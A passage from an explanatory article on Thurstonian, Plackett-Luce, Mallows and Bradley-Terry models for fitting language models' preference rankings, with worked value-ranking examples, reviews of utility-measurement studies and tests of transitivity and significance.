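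The best number of texts to compare at once depended on the task. For building the database, pairs gave more accurate results than groups of five with the same total amount of text, and accuracy levelled off after about 30 repeats. To score a new text quickly, Kim and colleagues had a model rank it alongside five texts with known scores. Scores from these groups of six converged faster than scores from pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. After three rankings, the score was within one point of a reference score based on groups of 30.

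This result supports using short rankings to collect data efficiently, but convergence shows only that more answers would barely change the score. The task was also easier than estimating a whole value ordering, because the other five scores were already fixed. When a new text ranked below all the others every time, the model gave no finite estimate of its score, so Kim and colleagues set it just below the lowest known score.

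## What do Thurstonian models assume?

Thurstonian models replace the Gumbel noise of the Plackett-Luce model with Gaussian noise, which follows a symmetrical bell curve. *The Measurement of Value* mentions an early use of these models to measure people's judgments of how serious different offences were. Researchers now use the same method to assign utilities to a language model's choices.

### From noisy utilities to win rates

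In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone assumed that an item, such as a handwriting sample, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. He also assumed that a person comparing two samples picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

A Thurstonian model assumes that each item x has a latent utility U(x), drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μx and standard deviation σx. The latent ordering runs from the highest mean to the lowest. If the data are pairwise choices, the model draws new utilities for every comparison, so separate choices can form a cycle by chance. If the data are full rankings, it draws one set of utilities per answer and sorts them.

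Item x wins when U(x) − U(y) is above zero. If the two utilities are independent, this difference is also Gaussian, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the win rate:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. Suppose honesty has a mean utility of 1, care has a mean utility of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Honesty then ranks above care with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.

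The Personality Project, a psychology website, justifies Gaussian noise by treating each decision as the sum of many independent influences, since such sums tend to be Gaussian. This argument may apply to a language model that reasons at length before choosing. Buchanan and Foster showed that the noise is Gumbel when a model answers with a single token, so the Gaussian model is only an approximation in that case.

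### Equal, unequal and correlated utilities

Thurstone's full law also allows the two utilities to be correlated. If r is their correlation, the standard deviation of the difference is √(σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy). Estimating a separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than win rates, so Thurstone listed five cases with different simplifying assumptions. Researchers mostly use two of these cases, and both set the correlations to zero.

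**Case V** gives every item the same standard deviation, so equal gaps in utility always produce equal win rates. Thurstone warned against assuming equal standard deviations without an experimental test, and his *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for choosing between this case and the next.

**Case III** gives each item its own standard deviation, so pairs with equal win rates can have different gaps in mean utility. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens, A, B and C, whose standard deviations are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. If their mean utilities are 0, 1 and 2.5 in units of A's standard deviation, B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, even though the second gap is 50% larger.

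Case III can also describe an item that tends to come either first or last. In the earlier example with twelve answers of HCF and eight of CFH, honesty beat each of the other values 60% of the time, while care always beat fairness. Case III can nearly reproduce these rates if honesty has a very large standard deviation. Case V cannot, because honesty would need a higher mean than care to beat it 60% of the time, and would then have to beat fairness at least as often as care does.

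The utilities of two items can be positively or negatively correlated. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood may think better of both items, while a strong contrast may make one look worse because the other looks good. In a language model, reasoning about deception might raise the utilities of both honesty and fairness. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt's *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* describes models that estimate these correlations, including some in which a few shared factors influence many items.

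A Gaussian model cannot represent a majority cycle, whatever its variances and correlations. One item's win rate over another is above 0.5 exactly when its mean is higher, and the means always form an order.

### Fitting the twenty rankings

Case V is easy to fit because we can convert each win rate into a distance between two utilities. The distance is the number t for which Φ(t) equals the win rate. Honesty's win rate of 0.70 over care gives an estimated distance of 0.52, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two utilities.

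| | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 0.86 |
| Care | −0.52 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.45 |
| Fairness | −1.28 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.32 |
| Liberty | −1.64 | −1.64 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.99 |

The six distances don't agree perfectly. Honesty is 0.52 above care and care is 0.67 above fairness, which would put honesty 1.20 above fairness, but the direct comparison gives 1.28. The least-squares solution chooses utilities whose differences come as close as possible to all six distances. When every pair has a win rate, each utility is the mean of its row. Mosteller (1951) showed in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* that the usual procedure for Case V is this least-squares solution.

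The order is again HCFL, and the predicted win rates are close to the observed ones:

| Pair | Observed win rate | Case V |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Care over fairness | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fairness over liberty | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Care over liberty | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Honesty over liberty | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The largest error is for honesty over care. Both values beat liberty 19 times out of 20, which suggests that they are equally far above it and pulls their utilities together. But lopsided win rates are weak evidence about distance. One more win for honesty over care would change the distance between those two from 0.52 to 0.67, while one fewer win for either over liberty would change its distance from liberty from 1.64 to 1.28. Thurstone therefore recommended giving lopsided win rates less weight. Under his formula, a win rate of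 0.95 gets about two fifths as much weight as one of 0.70.

### Why full rankings are harder

The calculation above uses only the pairwise win rates. To fit a Thurstonian model to whole rankings, we need the probability of an order such as HCFL, which occurs when three differences are all positive: honesty minus care, care minus fairness, and fairness minus liberty.

We can't multiply the three win rates to get the probability of an order, because neighbouring differences share a value. An unusually high utility for care makes it more likely to beat fairness but less likely to lose to honesty. If all four values had the same mean utility, multiplying three win rates of 0.5 would give 1/8, but each of the 24 orders must have probability 1/24.

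The correct probability is an integral over all three differences together. It has no simple formula, but with only four values a computer can calculate it numerically. For the fitted utilities, the integral gives HCFL a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.39 from multiplying the win rates and an observed share of 0.35. For n values, the integral has n − 1 dimensions, or 139 for the 140 statements that Zheng and colleagues used. By contrast, the probability of a ranking under the Plackett-Luce model is a product of fractions.

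Many studies avoid the integral by working with pairs. Thurstone's *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), for example, treated each ranking as a set of pairwise judgements. But pairs alone can't show whether the Thurstonian model predicts whole rankings well. Tsai and Yao note in *Testing Thurstonian Case V ranking models using posterior predictive checks* that standard tests of fit are of limited use for Case V ranking models, even with few items. They instead studied simulating rankings from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones.

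### What the data cannot determine

Adding the same number to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Liberty's utility of −0.99 means only that liberty tends to rank below the average of these four values, not that the language model dislikes it. Ratios between utilities aren't meaningful either, so honesty's 0.86 and care's 0.45 don't show that the model values honesty almost twice as much as care.

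The scale is arbitrary too, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all win rates the same. Case V therefore measures utilities in units of noise. If one language model's utility gaps are twice as wide as another's, its preferences may be stronger or its noise may be half as large, and the choices alone can't show which.

Some correlations also can't be detected from rankings. For example, if a mood raises every utility by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Mosteller proved that Case V needs only equal correlations between items, not zero correlations, and that the calculation stays the same. This weakens a check that Thurstone made in 1931 with data from 370 people who ranked twenty handwriting specimens. He predicted each pair's win rate from how often each specimen received each rank, treating the two specimens' ranks as independent. The average error was only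 0.0078, and he concluded that the utilities were uncorrelated, but the test could not have detected a shift shared by all the specimens.

Unequal standard deviations are also hard to interpret. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, points out that several sets of variances and correlations can describe the same data. For any Case III model, another model with equal variances and different correlations fits the data equally well. A high standard deviation for honesty therefore doesn't establish that honesty fluctuates more than the other values.

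With four values, Case III has six unknowns after we fix the origin and scale, but we have only six win rates to estimate them from, so a close fit would be weak evidence for it. Case V has three unknowns, so the six win rates can at least partly test it.

### Unanimous choices

No finite distance corresponds to a win rate of 1, because Φ(t) approaches 1 but never reaches it. A unanimous preference can therefore make the estimates diverge without limit, as it can with Plackett-Luce worths.

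In the twenty-ranking example, only the single LFCH answer prevents this. Without it, honesty and care would both beat liberty 19 times out of 19, and the least-squares calculation would fail. A common remedy is to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. Counting 18.5 wins out of 19 puts liberty at −1.17, while counting 18.9 puts it at −1.48. The order is the same, but liberty's distance from the other values depends on the correction the researcher chose.

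*How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) also explains maximum likelihood, which can handle some unanimous pairs. Without LFCH, liberty still beats fairness four times, fairness beats care four times and care beats honesty five times, and these upsets limit how far apart the utilities can get. But if liberty lost every comparison, its utility would need a prior to stay finite, as its worth would under the Plackett-Luce model.

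### *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues applied a Thurstonian model to a much longer list. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They presented each forced choice in both orders, asked each version ten times at temperature 1.0, and pooled the answers into a win rate.

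Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to test them all this way. The researchers instead chose pairs in stages:

1. They drew a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted the utilities.
2. They looked for untested pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.
3. They put some of these pairs to the language model, added the answers and fitted the utilities again.
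4. They repeated the search with the new estimates.

Comparing outcomes of similar utility produced a more accurate fit than comparing the same number of random pairs. A model's choice between two such outcomes is hard to predict, so it provides more information than a choice with an obvious answer, such as between a free kayak and an asteroid impact.

Each outcome had its own mean and variance, as in Case III. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the estimated means at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, and they were more sensitive to the number of samples than to temperature. Correlation ignores scale, so the gaps between the means could still have grown or shrunk with temperature.

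Besides the greater decisiveness described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues report two main signs of coherence, both of which became stronger in more capable models:

- **Few cycles:** For random sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. For a model that answered at random it would be 25%.
- **Held-out accuracy:** The fitted utilities more often identified the preferred outcome in pairs that the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

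They also tested the utilities on uncertain outcomes, such as a lottery with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This tests how far apart the utilities of outcomes are, as well as their order.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the proprietary ones included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trend with capability therefore can't show how today's models would score. Later studies have used the same approach with newer models and different lists.

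### Educational values in GPT-5.1

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used the method to study GPT-5.1's preferences about teaching. An expert panel helped develop 48 principles, such as treating errors as chances to learn. Each principle became three scenarios: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. This gave 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs, few enough to test them all. GPT-5.1 answered each pair ten times, five in each order, for 102,960 answers in all.

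Only 22 of 10,000 random sets of three scenarios formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted the preferred scenario in 92.79% of pairs. Autenrieth measured that accuracy on the same pairs used to fit the utilities, so it isn't comparable with a held-out figure. However, the utility model had fewer than 300 free parameters for over 10,000 pairs, so overfitting probably added little to the accuracy. GPT-5.1 split its answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, and some of the errors may come from these ties.

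The utilities ran from +6.62, for adapting material to a learner with a visual impairment, to −9.65, for presenting Western culture as superior. The second lowest was −6.89, but we shouldn't infer much from the size of the gap between the lowest two. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 7,606 pairs (74%), and when its choices are unanimous, we can tell that two utilities are far apart but not how far.

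The list also helps to explain the good fit. About two thirds of the pairs compare scenarios of different types, such as one that follows a principle with one that contradicts another. If GPT-5.1 always preferred following a principle to a neutral scenario, and a neutral scenario to contradicting a principle, a rule based only on these three types would predict 84% of the choices, guessing whenever both scenarios were of the same type. That rule would not show which principles GPT-5.1 puts first.

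Autenrieth's results by topic suggest that something like this happened. The average win rate was 60% for scenarios about emotions and 41% for scenarios about preparing for advanced AI, with the other six topics in between. Differences within topics were much larger. The worldview scenarios averaged 50% but included both the third-highest utility and the lowest. The scale therefore seems to separate good teaching from bad more clearly than it orders the values behind good teaching. Comparing only the 48 scenarios that follow a principle would test that ordering more directly.

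### Measuring damage from training

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses a Thurstonian model to check whether training had damaged a language model's preferences. Researchers sometimes give a model a new belief or habit by training it on invented documents. The paper compares two ways of doing this. One trains the finished chat model directly. The other, called grafting, trains an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved before the model learned to act as an assistant) and adds the resulting changes to the finished model.

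They collected 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons among 500 items. They read the probabilities of the possible answer tokens instead of sampling repeated answers. They set every standard deviation to 1, as in Case V, so they only had to estimate the means.

To summarise each fit, they calculated its decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all 124,750 pairs, where P is the predicted win rate. Decisiveness is 0 if every predicted win rate is 50% and approaches 1 as every predicted choice nears certainty. The twenty-ranking example would score 0.65, or 65 on the table's 0–100 scale.

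| Model | Before training | After direct training | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The first two rows average results for four habits, such as self-promotion, while the DeepSeek row comes from one habit and a single training run. Grafting did less damage in all three models.

Cycles would lower the score just as indifference would, because the fit gives items in a cycle similar utilities, as the Plackett-Luce model does. We would need the raw choices to tell the two apart.

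Nutter and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the items, which shows how much the result depends on which items were in the list. This method treats the adaptively chosen comparisons as fixed and does not measure differences between training runs or the effects of option order.

### What else produces a good fit?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from their results that language models have coherent value systems. High held-out accuracy shows that one scale predicts most of a model's choices, but it doesn't show what the scale measures. A model that always picked the longer description, or the more pleasant-sounding one, would have no cycles in its choices, and they would be almost perfectly predictable.

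Accuracy also depends on how varied the list is. Suppose the items' mean utilities follow a bell curve and each utility has the same noise. If the means vary as much as the noise does, the true ordering predicts 75% of single choices. If they vary three times as much, it predicts 90%, although the noise hasn't changed. Adding a few disasters and large prizes to a list can therefore raise accuracy without making the language model any more coherent.

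The rate of cycles also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. When three outcomes are far apart, with win rates of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.999, independent choices form a cycle only about 0.1% of the time. For honesty, care and fairness in the twenty-ranking example, they would form one 12% of the time, even though the majority preferences are consistent. Most random sets of three from a long, varied list are easy to order. Nutter and colleagues set a harder test by choosing sets of three that were next to each other in the fitted ranking.

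Accuracy is also a weak test of the Thurstonian model itself, because it checks only which item wins. In the twenty-ranking example, any utilities in the order HCFL match all six majorities. To test the Gaussian assumptions, we would need to compare predicted and observed win rates. Accuracy can also be high even when the answers come from several orderings.

Even if a scale does measure values, those values may not be a lasting property of the model. Mazeika and colleagues also told a language model to answer as particular politicians, and fitted utilities to each role. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The same network can evidently produce very different utilities depending on the role it plays. The utilities fitted without such an instruction might likewise belong to the assistant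 role the model learned in training.

Some of their other results are harder to explain with a simple rule. Choosing the longer description would not make a lottery's utility match the average utility of its outcomes. A general estimate of how pleasant each outcome is might, if the model weighted it by the stated probabilities. They could also predict the utilities from the network's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the network represents information related to the utilities, but information about pleasantness could produce the same result.

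A more direct test would compare the fitted utilities with these simpler explanations. Researchers could have people rate how pleasant each outcome sounds, record the length of each description, and see how well those two measures predict the held-out choices. The most useful pairs would have outcomes that sound equally pleasant but favour different values, such as a painful truth and a comforting lie. If the fitted utilities predicted those choices much better than the ratings did, researchers would have stronger grounds for calling the utilities values.

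## Which of the three models fits, and does the choice change the ordering?

In the twenty-ranking example, the Mallows, Plackett-Luce and Thurstonian models all return HCFL, and they disagree only about the size of the gaps.

| Pair | Observed | Mallows | Plackett-Luce | Thurstone (Case V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over care | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Care over fairness | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
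| Fairness over liberty | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Honesty over fairness | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Care over liberty | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Honesty over liberty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The Mallows model must give every pair of neighbouring values the same win rate, while the other two models put honesty and care closer together than care and fairness. The largest error in the table is for care over liberty, where the Mallows model predicts a win rate of 0.88 and the observed rate is 0.95. But if the true rate were 0.88, care would win at least 19 of 20 comparisons about 29% of the time, so the error is weak evidence against the model.

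### Weak and strong transitivity

The three models agree partly because they make similar assumptions about how win rates fit together. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, defines three conditions on how often x must then beat z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least half the time, which rules out majority cycles.
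- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least the smaller of the other two win rates.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the larger of the two.

Plackett-Luce and Case V both imply strong transitivity. So does the Mallows model, because the higher-ranked item's win rate rises with the number of places between the two items. Case III, which gives each item its own standard deviation, implies only moderate transitivity. This follows from a result in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) about models that divide each utility gap by a measure of distance between the items.

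*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a narrower family, in which each item has one score and the win rate depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. The win rates of all three models belong to this family, although the scores in the Mallows model must be evenly spaced.

Win rates can satisfy strong transitivity without fitting any single-score model. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars. A buyer chooses the more economical car whenever the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise tends to choose the more comfortable one. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 choices, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8. If each car had a single score, car 1's score would have to exceed car 2's by more than car 3's exceeds car 4's, so car 1 would beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car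 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in only 7 of 8 choices, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it is more economical by at least 10 kilometres per litre.

The twenty rankings pass this test. Fairness beats liberty more often than honesty beats care (0.75 against 0.70), so care should beat liberty at least as often as honesty beats fairness, and it does (0.95 against 0.90). But each difference amounts to one ranking out of twenty.

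Finding no majority cycle in a small sample doesn't establish weak transitivity either. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore assumes that transitivity fails and tests whether the data contradict that assumption. The test measures how strongly the win rates contradict each possible cycle of three items and uses the smallest result. In the twenty-ranking example, the least implausible cycle is honesty over fairness, fairness over care and care over honesty. This cycle could be real only if honesty's 14–6 lead over care and care's 15–5 lead over fairness were both due to chance. These leads contribute 3.3 and 5.2 to the test statistic. Their total of 8.5 exceeds the 1% threshold of 7.29, so the test rejects the assumption that transitivity fails. The result is only a rough guide, because the test assumes that all comparisons are independent,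 and the six comparisons within one ranking are not. Toyoda's simulations also used at least 100 comparisons per pair, compared with 20 here.

### One ordering that breaks strong transitivity

A model's answers can break strong transitivity even when they come from a single latent ordering. Suppose three values have mean utilities of 1.0 for a, 0.8 for b and 0 for c. The standard deviations are 0.1 for a and b, but 3 for c, which the language model sometimes ranks first and sometimes last. Thurstone's formula gives:

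- a over b: Φ(0.2/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) = 0.92
- b over c: Φ(0.8/√(0.1² + 3²)) = 0.61
- a over c: Φ(1.0/√(0.1² + 3²)) = 0.63

Strong transitivity requires a to beat c at least 92% of the time. In fact, a beats c 63% of the time, which meets only the moderate condition. Violating strong transitivity therefore doesn't show that the answers come from several orderings.

In this example, the choice of method also changes the ordering. Even with unlimited data, the methods split as follows:

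| Order | Methods |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | Kemeny, Mallows, Plackett-Luce fitted to whole rankings, Thurstone Case III |
| a, c, b | Borda, Bradley-Terry fitted to pairs, Thurstone Case V |

The methods in the second row take into account how badly b does against a. Although b beats c in 61% of answers, it beats a in only 8%, while c beats a in 37%. The win rates add up to about 0.68 for b and 0.76 for c, and the Bradley-Terry model follows these totals. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for the model's best fit, which make each item's predicted number of wins equal its observed number. If every pair has been compared equally often, the model's ordering is always the Borda order.

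Breaking rankings into pairs barely changed the Plackett-Luce worths in the twenty-ranking example, but here it reverses the order of b and c. As in the earlier disagreement between Borda and Kemeny, each order has some support, because the language model usually puts b above c, but c has the better average position.

### Comparing the fits on whole rankings

A stricter comparison uses the probability that each model assigns to whole rankings. The log-likelihood of the twenty answers is −40.7 under Plackett-Luce and −42.9 under Mallows. But Plackett-Luce has an advantage because it fits three numbers to the data, while Mallows fits only θ once the centre is fixed. The Akaike information criterion corrects for this by, in effect, subtracting one from the log-likelihood for each fitted number, which gives −43.7 for Plackett-Luce and −43.9 for Mallows. This correction still doesn't account for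 choosing the Mallows centre from 24 possible orders.

Held-out likelihood doesn't require counting parameters. We leave out one answer, fit the model to the other nineteen, and record the logarithm of the probability the model gives the missing answer. We repeat this for each of the twenty answers, and the logarithms sum to about −44.4 for Plackett-Luce and −44.8 for Mallows.

Almost all of that difference comes from one answer, LFCH. When LFCH is left out of the fit, Plackett-Luce gives it a probability of about 1 in 9,000, and Mallows gives it 1 in 14,000. The two models score almost the same on the other nineteen answers. Scoring Case V the same way would require a numerical integral for every ranking, but its predicted win rates are so close to those of Plackett-Luce that twenty answers probably aren't enough to tell the two models apart.

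More answers would help distinguish the models. If the fitted Plackett-Luce model were exactly right, its log-likelihood would exceed the fitted Mallows model's by an average of 0.064 per new answer. Twenty answers would give it an average lead of only 1.3, which chance could easily reverse, while a hundred would give it 6.4. For Bayesian fits, the WAIC statistic estimates held-out performance without refitting. *Bayesian Inference for Vertex-Series-Parallel Partial Orders* (2023) uses it to compare Mallows and Plackett-Luce models.

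### Checking whether the better model is good enough

The model with the higher held-out score may still describe the data badly. To check, we can simulate many sets of twenty rankings from the fitted model and compare them with the real set. About 1 in 110 simulated sets would contain LFCH under Plackett-Luce, compared with the 1 in 150 found earlier for Mallows, so neither model explains the LFCH ranking in the real set well. This test is somewhat unfair because we chose LFCH after seeing it. If we count any ranking with at least five disagreements with HCFL, about 7% of simulated sets would contain one under Mallows and 5% under Plackett-Luce. The misfit is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't strong evidence against either model.

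Researchers can also check whether the predicted win rates are calibrated. For a long list, they can take all pairs with a predicted win rate between 0.7 and 0.8 and see whether about three quarters of new comparisons go the predicted way. But four values give only six pairs, and with twenty answers per pair, a win rate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is larger than any error in the table above.

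The number of parameters matters more as the list grows. For 140 values, Mallows has one dispersion parameter, Plackett-Luce and Case V each have 139 free parameters, and Case III has 278. A simpler model can predict better when data are scarce, even if its assumptions are partly wrong. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which a Plackett-Luce model assumed the wrong form for how rankings depended on other variables. With 500 observations, it still predicted better than a more flexible model. The two were roughly equal with 2,000, and Plackett-Luce was worse with 10,000. But when the noise in different items was linked, which Plackett-Luce cannot represent, its predictions were far from the truth at every sample size.

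The Mallows model is a sensible starting point for about twenty full rankings of a short list, and Plackett-Luce is worth adding to see whether some adjacent values are closer together than others. Case III requires far more data, and is worth fitting only if there is reason to think that some values vary more than others.

### Partial lists, pairs and ties

All three models can handle full rankings, but they differ when each answer ranks only part of the list. Plackett-Luce needs no changes, because the same worths apply to any subset. The Mallows model's parameters don't carry over in this way. Deleting fairness from HCFL, for example, leaves honesty next to care and care next to liberty. A Mallows model of these three values would give both pairs the same win rate, but the model fitted to all four gives 0.76 for the first pair and 0.88 for the second.

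A Mallows model can still use partial lists by treating each answer as a fragment of an unseen full ranking. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) explains how to average over the full rankings that could have produced each fragment. The model can also use pairwise choices, with an extra error probability that allows the choices to contradict each other. But with only a few short lists, the model's central ranking can be unstable, as Hao and Austerweil found with diseases.

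For partial lists I'd therefore start with Plackett-Luce, although it isn't always more accurate. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) cites a potato-ranking example in which Plackett-Luce had a larger error than Mallows in estimating the consensus.

Bradley-Terry and Case V are the simplest options for separate pairwise choices, and both have versions that allow ties. In the Thurstonian version, the answer is "no preference" when the two noisy utilities differ by less than a threshold estimated from the data.

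In Cattelan's example, 303 Viennese students compared six universities for a semester abroad. Counting each tie as half a win for each university gives London a 66% chance of being preferred to Paris. A model with a threshold for ties gives 61% for London, 11% for no preference and 28% for Paris. Both methods rank the six universities in the same order. For rankings that contain ties, *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes software that fits an extended Plackett-Luce model.

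### When close items change places

In the same student data, the choice of model reverses the order of two close items. In the direct comparison, 144 students preferred St. Gallen and 134 preferred Barcelona. There are no majority cycles, so Kemeny's method puts St. Gallen third and Barcelona fourth. The Thurstonian model puts Barcelona third, with a score of 0.333 against 0.325, because Barcelona did better than St. Gallen against Milan and Stockholm. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 0.04, five times the difference, so the data do not settle which university should rank higher.

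The models are most likely to order two values differently when those values have a win rate near 0.5 against each other but different records against the rest of the list. Kemeny's method relies mainly on the direct comparison between the two, while a single-score model also uses every indirect comparison. When the models disagree about the order of two values, reporting a tie is safer than using the order from the model with the slightly better fit.

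*Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (Magnot, 2026) models the case where comparing x with y does not give the exact opposite of comparing y with x. It adds a distortion for each of the two items to the difference between their scores. If every distortion is smaller than half the narrowest gap between neighbouring scores, no pair is reversed. In the Case V fit, the narrowest gap is the 0.41 between honesty and care, so distortions below about 0.20 could not change the order.

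### Evidence from repeated sampling

Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, including Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, on a much larger set of repeated answers. They ranked language models by mathematical ability, not values by importance. Twenty models answered 30 questions from each of four competitions, 80 times per question. The reference ranking ordered the models by average accuracy.

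With all 80 answers, most methods gave nearly the same order. Their average Kendall tau with the reference was between 0.93 and 0.95, depending on the competition, and between 19 and 34 methods matched it exactly. The worst scored 0.68. With only one answer per question, the best method in each competition scored between 0.78 and 0.86. When the researchers pooled all 120 questions, 21 methods, including Borda and Copeland, tied for the best score of 0.865. The number of answers mattered more than the choice among the better methods.

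A method can also be stable without closely matching the reference. On the pooled questions, Nanson's method, a voting rule, had the highest agreement between its one-answer and 80-answer rankings, at 0.89, but its one-answer rankings had a tau of only 0.81 with the order by accuracy.

The treatment of ties also made a difference. Two language models tie on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. A version of Bradley-Terry that accounts for ties matched the reference exactly in all four competitions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, which use only the wins here, matched it exactly in one.

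Hariri and colleagues also show that more data may not remove such a difference. In their example, three models answer eight questions. Model A alone solves three, A and B both solve three others, and B and C both solve the last two. A has the highest accuracy, with six correct answers to B's five and C's two, and it beats each of the others more often than it loses to them. Yet the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, because dropping the ties leaves B with a 3–0 record against C, while A's record against C is 6–2. Repeating the same eight results any number of times gives the same ranking. A study of values that discards "equally important" answers could misorder the values in the same way.

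The close agreement between methods may not hold for values. In the hardest competition, the models' average accuracy ranged from 8% to 55%, so many pairs were easy to order. Values that a language model ranks almost equally would probably produce more disagreement between methods, and there would be no accuracy score to show which method came closest.

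## When is an apparent preference only sampling noise?

A model with no preferences can still appear to have a value ordering, because some values come out slightly ahead by luck even in random shuffles. The table shows roughly the average results you would get if you simulated many sets of random shuffles of honesty, care, fairness and liberty, and sorted the values in each set by mean rank.

| Random rankings | Mean rank of the first value | Mean rank of the last value | Win rate of first over last |
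|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.57 |

Even when the rankings are random, the top value after five runs beats the bottom one in about four answers out of five, which most readers would take for a real preference. Unanimous results are also common with so few runs, with about three 5–0 results in every eight sets of five rankings. After 100 runs the gaps are small, but reporting only the order would hide that.

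The absence of a majority cycle is weak evidence that a preference is real, because the majorities from many random rankings of three values form a cycle only about 9% of the time. A second batch of rankings is a better test, because two batches of random rankings of four values give the same order only about once in 24 attempts, regardless of batch size.

### Testing for any order at all

The Friedman test asks whether the answers favour any value over another. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it tries to reject, is that all orders are equally likely. Like Kendall's W, it uses S, the spread of the rank sums, which was 1,134 for the twenty rankings. With m rankings of n values, the statistic is

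12S / (mn(n + 1)) = 13,608 / 400 = 34.0

This statistic also equals m(n − 1)W. For random rankings of four values, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.8 in 5% of sets. A value of 34.0 or more would occur about twice in ten million sets, so random shuffling does not plausibly explain the twenty answers.

That doesn't establish the order HCFL. Suppose a model always put liberty last and shuffled the other three values, so that the rank sums were 40, 40, 40 and 80. The Friedman statistic would be 36.0, higher than in the example, although the order of the first three values would be arbitrary.

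### Testing each pair

To find out which positions are settled, we can test each pair of values separately. If the model had no preference between honesty and care, each answer would be like a fair coin toss. Twenty tosses would split 14–6 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 0.115. This two-sided p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, so a 14–6 split isn't enough to rule out chance.

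Testing six pairs makes a false result more likely than testing one. With twenty random rankings, each pair has a 4.1% chance of reaching p < 0.05, so on average about one false result would appear in every four sets of six pairs. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

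| Pair | Result | p-value | Holm threshold | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over liberty | 19–1 | 0.00004 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Care over liberty | 19–1 | 0.00004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Honesty over fairness | 18–2 | 0.0004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Care over fairness | 15–5 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | No |
| Fairness over liberty | 15–5 | 0.041 | Not reached | No |
| Honesty over care | 14–6 | 0.115 | Not reached | No |

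The correction keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%. It doesn't require the six comparisons to be independent, which matters because all six come from the same answers.

### A partial order as the result

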